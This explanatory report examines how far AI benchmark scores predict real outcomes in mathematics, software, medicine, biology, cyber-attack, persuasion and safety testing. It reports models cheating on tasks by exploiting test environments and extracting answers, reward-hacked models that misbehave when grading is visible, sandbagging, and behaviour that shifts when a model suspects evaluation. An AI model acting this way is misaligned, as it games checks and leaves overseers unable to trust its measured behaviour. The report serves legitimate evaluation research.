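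*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but not yet published. Four systems (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams) had 24 hours to write proofs without human help. Thirty expert referees graded the resulting 39 proofs, with at least two referees grading each proof without seeing the system's name. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor revisions.

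Any single system solved at most seven problems, since the total counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems succeeded. The total is a poor estimate of the share of research problems that AI can solve. The organisers wanted problems with proofs of at most eight pages, which probably made them easier than most. But they also chose problems without a standard solution, and several other models had failed all ten in preliminary tests. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some proofs were borderline between a pass and a fail, so the total depends partly on judgement.

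The referees' comments are more informative than the total. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. They sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Grading against an answer key would miss these faults whenever the final answer was right.

A computer can check a whole proof if the author writes it in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses this method on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

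The two successes are almost certainly correct, provided that the Lean version of each problem states it correctly. The failures are harder to interpret because the model must both find a proof and translate it into Lean, which can be an enormous job. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The budget also affects the results. In further attempts outside the benchmark, with a larger budget per attempt, Astra solved three more of the problems, each at a cost above the $300 limit.

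Claude Fable 5, one of the models that solved none of the Erdős problems, had scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in June, according to Digital Applied. Both tests cover advanced mathematics and are checked automatically, but the Erdős problems require complete formal proofs that nobody has found, whereas FrontierMath's writers already know the answers to their problems.

### When the model cheats

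A check can also fail because the model cheats. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks. In some runs, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

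It then had to decide how to score these runs. The data allow three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same runs of the same model, because the estimates define success differently. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model accomplishes within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have been able to complete the same tasks without cheating. If cheating counts as success, the result measures how often the model gets past the check, which is useful to someone worried about security but reveals little about engineering skill.

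Discarding the runs assumes that they resemble the remaining ones, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate this high. The missing data helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different figures from the same model.

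### Reading the logs

To choose between these treatments, an evaluator has to know which runs involved cheating. That information is in the logs rather than the pass/fail results. The logs record what the agent was told, what it wrote while reasoning, which tools it used and what they returned. METR searches its logs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the runs that look suspicious.

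Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that all evaluators of agents should analyze logs. They collected examples of logs that explained misleading scores. Some agents scored higher because they had found the official repair in a project's version history. Others looked less capable than they were because they lacked a necessary tool or had refused a task and been marked as failing it.

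Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. It commonly reports pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This is a demanding measure: an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each attempt has only a 33% chance of five successes.

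The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's own policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those two averages imply that the excluded tasks averaged only about 1.6%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from dropping tasks that the agents almost never passed five times in a row. Broken tasks would produce this pattern, but so would very hard ones, and the researchers had started their search with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time. They reduced the risk of confusing the two by looking for tasks on which the stronger agents did worse and by checking each question by hand.

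The logs also showed differences that did not appear in the score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

The logs are too long for people to read in full, so Kirgis and colleagues used language models as judges, which can also be wrong. The researchers recommend comparing a sample of the judges' labels with human ones and do not claim that log analysis is enough to make an evaluation trustworthy.

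### From scores to finished work

Even a correctly scored test does not show whether people get more done with the system. In early 2025, the best models could fix between 40% and 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In an experiment METR ran from February to June of that year, experienced open-source developers who used AI tools took about 20% longer over their tasks (METR, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026), although test scores alone would have suggested that they would work faster.

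The result is now old, and METR has had trouble updating it. It began a larger experiment in August 2025 but considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools, partly because developers chose which tasks to include. One participant quoted by METR (2026) compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers leave out tasks they no longer want to do without AI, the experiment loses the tasks on which AI probably helps most and will tend to understate the benefit.

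The amount of code developers produce is easier to measure but is a weaker guide to what they achieve. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which the maintainers' verdicts give some reason to doubt. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

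Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Still, the 6% figure is evidence that mathematicians find these systems useful in real research, which benchmark scores cannot establish.

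### Research without an answer key

The value of a research project depends on whether the question was worth asking and whether other experts believe the answer. There are no hidden tests for either, so evaluators have mostly relied on indirect evidence.

The easiest way to evaluate how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

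METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

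This comparison is more informative than a survey, but it still measures progress by benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Allowing for these doubts, METR estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person does not carry over to the whole company.

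Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. But he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

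Even taken at face value, the findings do not show AI doing research by itself. According to Infobae, METR heard at Anthropic that AI contributes to the work mainly as an assistant, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

### How much of the job the check covers

The best-supported claims are in mathematics, and they are narrow. If Lean accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, the model has proved the theorem, and no later outcome could show otherwise. Claims about which model solves more problems with known answers are also well supported, at least where the problems are unpublished and errors in the answer key affect all models equally. Claims about mathematical research as a whole, which includes finding good questions and useful definitions, have much less support. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for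 testing this.

There is good evidence that models can often produce code changes that pass the tests when the task is short and well described. Showing that the changes are fit for use also requires human review, because tests rarely cover readability, the project's conventions or every effect on other code. The best estimate is that about half of the repairs that pass the tests are not fit for use, but it comes from three projects and from models that developers have since replaced.

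For open-ended research, the evidence supports the claims that AI helps researchers with parts of their work and that one company's models are improving faster on tests, but not yet the claim that agents can carry out a research project on their own. Lean can check a proof conclusively within minutes, but experts may need months to judge a piece of research, and they may disagree. Evaluators therefore have few outcomes to check research scores against, and by the time they have more, the tested model may no longer be in use.

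## Medicine, biology, cyber-attack and persuasion

An evaluator can inspect a bug fix or a proof as soon as the model finishes it. In medicine, biology, cyber-attack and persuasion, the outcome depends more on what other people do. A patient has to mention the right symptoms and follow the advice. A novice in a laboratory has to carry out written instructions by hand. An attacker has to get past defenders, and a persuader succeeds only if someone else changes their mind or behaviour.

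The usual tests in these domains ask the model questions or have it complete an exercise by itself, so they involve no patient, laboratory bench or defender. Their scores may therefore overstate how much the model would help someone who does not know what to ask, or understate how much it would help an expert who can spot its mistakes.

Real outcomes to check test scores against are also harder to find. Researchers cannot let novices try to make a dangerous virus, or let an AI agent attack a hospital's network, to validate a score. They instead use substitutes such as old hospital records, supervised laboratory tasks, simulated networks and donations of up to £1. These are closer to the real outcome than a set of questions, but still differ in ways that affect the results.

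### Exam questions and hospital records

Researchers mostly test medical language models on questions from medical exams. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most-cited papers on these models from the previous five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks built from such exams. The most common is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Examiners have refined this exam over decades by observing how people perform, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for models.

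In their 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the researchers checked MedQA against records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they found ten notes by doctors whose treatment plans included the correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching real cases.

All seven models in the published results did worse on the records than on MedQA. PMY MedLlama, a specialised medical model, fell from 75% on MedQA to 36%, and GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28%. Llama 3 scored only 54% on MedQA but did best on the records, with 48%. The paper describes the correlation between the two scores as modest, but across the seven models it is about −0.06. It rises to 0.18 without GPT-4, which often failed to answer when given real notes. Seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong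 relationship. Still, these results give a hospital no reason to choose the model with the best exam score.

Exam results were more informative about the strengths of a single model. Alaa and colleagues calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

JSL MedLlama, another medical model, had an α of 49%, compared with 37% over all its real cases. The researchers consider improvements of this kind small. However, the 37% includes the cases used to calculate α, so it is fairer to compare α with the model's accuracy on cases whose exam question it got wrong. Every question had ten matching cases, so the published figures imply that this accuracy was only about 18%. GPT-4 showed almost no difference, with 29% against about 26%. A correct exam answer was therefore often a useful sign that a model knew about a particular drug or diagnosis, although most of the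 models still failed on more than half of the matching cases.

The records are an imperfect criterion because two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to match cases. Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the format, because MedQA offers answer choices and hospital notes do not. When the questions had more choices, every model's score fell. The content also differs. MedQA's questions are disproportionately about diagnosis rather than treatment, and its patient descriptions contain little beyond what the question requires, whereas real notes are full of irrelevant details.

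### A chatbot with and without a user

Hospital records still leave out the patient's side of the conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, studied what happens when members of the public ask a chatbot for medical advice.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four arms. In three arms, participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each arm produced 600 responses.

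When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. In every group that used these models, people named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

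The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with only 39% of those on the users' final lists. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

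The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer answers had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For level of care, where everyone had to choose a single option, the gap between models alone and participants was about 13 percentage points.

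Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulations did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people varied much more. Other tests with simulated users, such as the airline benchmark described earlier, may have the same problem.

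Medical training does not necessarily close the gap between how well an AI performs alone and how well people perform with it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors.

The participants in the Oxford study were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain may use a chatbot differently. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. The study therefore cannot show how well people would do with a current chatbot, but it does show that a model that scores high when tested alone still needs to be tested with users.

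### Novices in a laboratory

Tests of biological knowledge already influence how companies release their models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but these results may not show how much the models would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and would also have to do the physical work.

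*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

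The primary endpoint, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The null result is imprecise because it is based on only nine successes. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

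The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The rates they observed were much lower, and they calculate that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The result excludes a large absolute effect under the trial's conditions. A rough calculation puts the difference in success rates between about −9 and +6 percentage points, well below the improvement of nearly 22 points the researchers had planned for. Access to mid-2025 models evidently did not enable most novices to complete the workflow in eight weeks. But when the harm would be severe, a change in a small success rate can also matter. If many people try, raising the rate from 5% to 10% doubles the number who succeed.

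Results on the individual tasks give some reason to think the models helped. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit.

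This estimate uses more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would provide. The researchers added it because low completion rates had limited their main analysis, and it measures the effect on a typical task rather than on the whole workflow. Its interval is also consistent with no effect. The trial therefore does not establish that models gave novices a 1.4-fold advantage, or that they gave no advantage.

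The participants' experience helps explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better for demonstrating manual skills. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

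The results could be different with 2026 models. These may make fewer errors with sequences, and novices may have become better at using them. Specialised biology tools could also help in ways that a general chatbot did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so its success rates do not show how many novices could complete a real project from scratch. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with 2026 models to find out how much those models help.

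### From cyber exercises to defended systems

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, isolated exercises in which an AI agent must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find hidden data. They are easy to score and repeat, and success is good evidence that the agent has a particular skill. But a real attack also requires the agent to choose among many skills, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes.

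The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses capture-the-flag challenges as well as cyber ranges, which are controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. The two kinds of test can show different amounts of progress. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges but significant improvement on multi-step simulations.

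AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps against a company network and one with 7 steps against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during the test added about the same amount of progress, and AISI observed no plateau. A score therefore applies only to the computing budget used in the test, and an attacker with more money might get further with the same model.

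The ranges also lack active defenders, according to *Security Jujitsu*, a blog post about the AISI paper. *Security Jujitsu* reports that results varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst. Without defenders in the test, it is hard to know whether the best run or a typical run is the better guide to real attacks. The best run may matter most if an attacker can keep trying until one goes well, but in a defended network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then blocks the next one.

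AISI also tests models without some of the safeguards that apply in public use. In a statement about an incident during its cyber testing, quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said it had deliberately disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch harmful requests, and that the public does not get access to the models under these conditions. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the results may overstate what an ordinary user could do with the released product.

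Evidence from real systems is scarcer and harder to turn into a success rate. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several models to look for security weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI describes the platform as a defended cloud environment and reports that the project found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is better evidence that models can help find flaws in real software than a practice exercise would be. But the models were working with the system's owners, so the project does not show how often they could break in if the owners were trying to stop them.

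Bengio and colleagues say that, according to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. These attacks involve real targets, but evidence that attackers used a model does not show how much it helped them or how often similar attempts failed.

AISI's tests are better evidence that models' cyber abilities are growing than of the danger to any particular system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and the newest models have begun to exceed the limits of the tests. Once a model can complete nearly every task, the test cannot show how much more it could do. ITPro's *AI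 is getting better at security* reports AISI's view that no single benchmark measures capability precisely, although the direction of change was consistent across models and methods. AISI also said it was unclear how the models would perform against real-world systems.

### Opinions, petitions and donations

Most studies of AI persuasion measure changes in stated opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model. But campaigners, charities and fraudsters usually want people to do something, and people do not always act on their opinions.

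*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations, most of them with an AI or human persuader. The first three experiments measured opinions about UK policies on a scale from 0 to 100. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. It shifted them by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

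In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm tried to raise money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. AI therefore outperformed the canvassers at raising money as well as at changing opinions.

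A test of opinions may still not identify the system or method that best changes behaviour. In the opinion experiments, the researchers told the models to provide information about the issue. But in the donation experiment, they told the model to explain what a donation would achieve, a method that had worked in an earlier study of behaviour.

That study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), used real petitions. Participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and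 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. However, correlations based on 15 and eight data points are imprecise, and by the standard calculation the true values could be as high as about 0.5 and 0.8. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16 and 24 percentage points, which left little variation for opinions to predict. The results are a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but they do not prove that the two outcomes are unrelated.

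Donating from a £1 survey bonus is also quite different from ordinary fundraising. The firm had previously raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money. The experiment paid people to stay in the conversation, whereas a real fundraiser first has to get their attention.

The canvassers had to type their messages to strangers, which may not be how they are most persuasive. In the opinion experiments, AI's lead over specially coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The findings therefore apply to text chat and may not hold for a conversation on a doorstep.

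The timing of the measurement also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the opinion experiments, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. It was still larger than the effect of human persuaders, which was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A test immediately after a conversation may be a good guide to one-off donations, but it greatly overstates lasting change.

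The strength of the evidence in the four domains depends on how closely the criterion resembles the real outcome and on how old the tested models are:

| Domain | Usual test | Best available criterion | Comparison made | Age of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinical decisions | Licensing-exam questions | Doctors' decisions in hospital records | Exam scores and accuracy on records were almost uncorrelated across seven models | 2023 to 2024 |
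| Medicine: advice to the public | Exam questions and simulated patients | Decisions by people using a chatbot | Exam scores were largely unrelated to users' results; simulated patients predicted them weakly or not at all | 2024 |
| Biology | Written questions about knowledge and laboratory methods | Laboratory tasks completed by novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models and 6.6% without; a doubling remains possible | Mid-2025 |
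| Cyber-attack | Isolated exercises and simulated networks | Results against defended real systems | Indirect only: models helped find real flaws in a test copy of AISI's platform | August 2024 to February 2026 for the simulated networks |
| Persuasion | Stated opinions after a conversation | Real donations and petition signatures | AI beat canvassers on opinions and donations, but effects on opinions did not predict effects on signatures | February 2026 for donations; 2025 to early 2026 for petitions |

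## Tests of how models choose to behave

The tests in medicine, biology, cyber-attack and persuasion mostly measure what a model can do, or what people can do with its help. A developer about to give a model access to its files also needs to know what the model will choose to do with that access. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, meaning whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

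Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for these tests than for most capability evaluations. Recognising a test does not enable a model to prove a theorem that is beyond its ability, but it may change whether the model deletes a colleague's files or asks first, because the model may act differently if it suspects that someone is grading the choice.

Capability evaluations can also be unreliable, because a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Sandbagging can only lower a capability score, but evaluation awareness can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is.

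### Worse behaviour in the test than in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They directly compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with the models' decisions in similar real situations, taken from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

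All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Depending on the model, they mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

OpenAI calls this somewhat surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. A developer who relied on this test would have overestimated how often the models ignore warnings in Codex. Overestimating is less dangerous than underestimating, but it could still lead the developer to work on the wrong problem.

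In up to about a quarter of the real cases, a model working for an actual user suspected that it was being evaluated. If such suspicions affect behaviour, they can affect it outside tests too.

### Guessing what the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen also looked at what the models thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall. The rate was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection.

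Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The agent should ignore those instructions, but a test of respecting warnings rewards it for obeying warnings it finds. Suppose that, during a test of respecting warnings, an agent finds a note in a configuration file that forbids changes to a database without approval. The agent will probably stop if it expects that kind of test. If it expects a test of prompt injection instead, it may dismiss the note as an attacker's trick, change the database and fail.

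These success rates do not show that the guess caused the behaviour. An oddly worded warning might both make a model suspect prompt injection and give it a good reason to ignore the warning. The researchers therefore changed what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation did not significantly change success. Stating the correct aim and stating an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions.

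This is good evidence that a model's idea of a test's aim affects its behaviour, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested has no effect of its own. The models already mentioned an evaluation in more than half of the test cases, so telling them about it often gave them no new information. Stating the correct aim is also close to giving an instruction, since an agent that knows the test is about respecting warnings knows to respect them.

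*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on the FORTRESS safety dataset. The model's reasoning sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. An evaluator who counted only how often the model mentioned a test would have missed this difference.

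The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The post reports that this model was no worse than the regular one on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Whether an evaluator judged the model safe or dangerous would therefore have depended on how visible the grading was.

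### Why a ranking can survive when the rate is wrong

The OpenAI comparison depends on how well the test cases match the real ones. According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that the match is approximate and that their sample of six models limits their conclusions.

Because the matching is only approximate, the gap may have a second explanation. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes evaluation awareness from "eval-deployment mismatch", where a model believes the test is real use but would still act differently after release because the test misrepresents the real setting. OpenAI designs its tests of this kind to elicit known misbehaviour, so models may be more likely to ignore warnings in the test than in ordinary programming work. If so, some of the gap would remain even if no model suspected it was being tested.

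All six models did worse on the test cases, but this would also be expected if the test cases were harder than the real ones. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong aim, which fits the researchers' explanation better than a general difference in difficulty does, although the pattern rests on only six models. The study also covers only one kind of behaviour in one product, so it does not show that other safety tests exaggerate misbehaviour.

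Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI concludes that the test remained useful for comparing models. A test can get every model's success rate wrong and still rank the models correctly if the error is about the same for each, for example if every score is 20 points too low.

Here the error varied by as much as 27 points between models, which is enough to reverse some comparisons. For example, if one model scored 50% in the test with a gap of 10.2 points and another scored 40% with a gap of 37.4, the first would succeed 60.2% of the time in real use and the second 77.4%. The ranking is most reliable for models whose scores are far apart or that misread the test about equally often. A developer choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but one deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the actual rate. Hsu and Arnesen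 say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly.

### Better behaviour when the model suspects a test

Other researchers have found the effect that OpenAI expected. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research and elsewhere, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Researchers can change a model's evaluation awareness by steering, which means adjusting the internal activity that corresponds to an idea while the model runs.

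According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, when an internal pattern that distinguished tests from conversations was suppressed in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, verbalised awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If these figures are right, the original 0% result was too reassuring. But suppressing the pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so some of the increase may not reflect how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

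A simpler method is to tell the model about the test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

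peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one change to the prompt in one artificial environment. On a separate programming task with exploitable flaws, which was not a honeypot, Fable 5.2 also cheated. The low rate in the honeypot therefore does not show that the model had stopped cheating in general.

The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about an evaluation changes little. However, peralice's line also described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which strongly hints at the aim and suggests the right response to an opportunity to cheat. Both results would make sense if what a model thinks a test is for matters more than knowing it is a test, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

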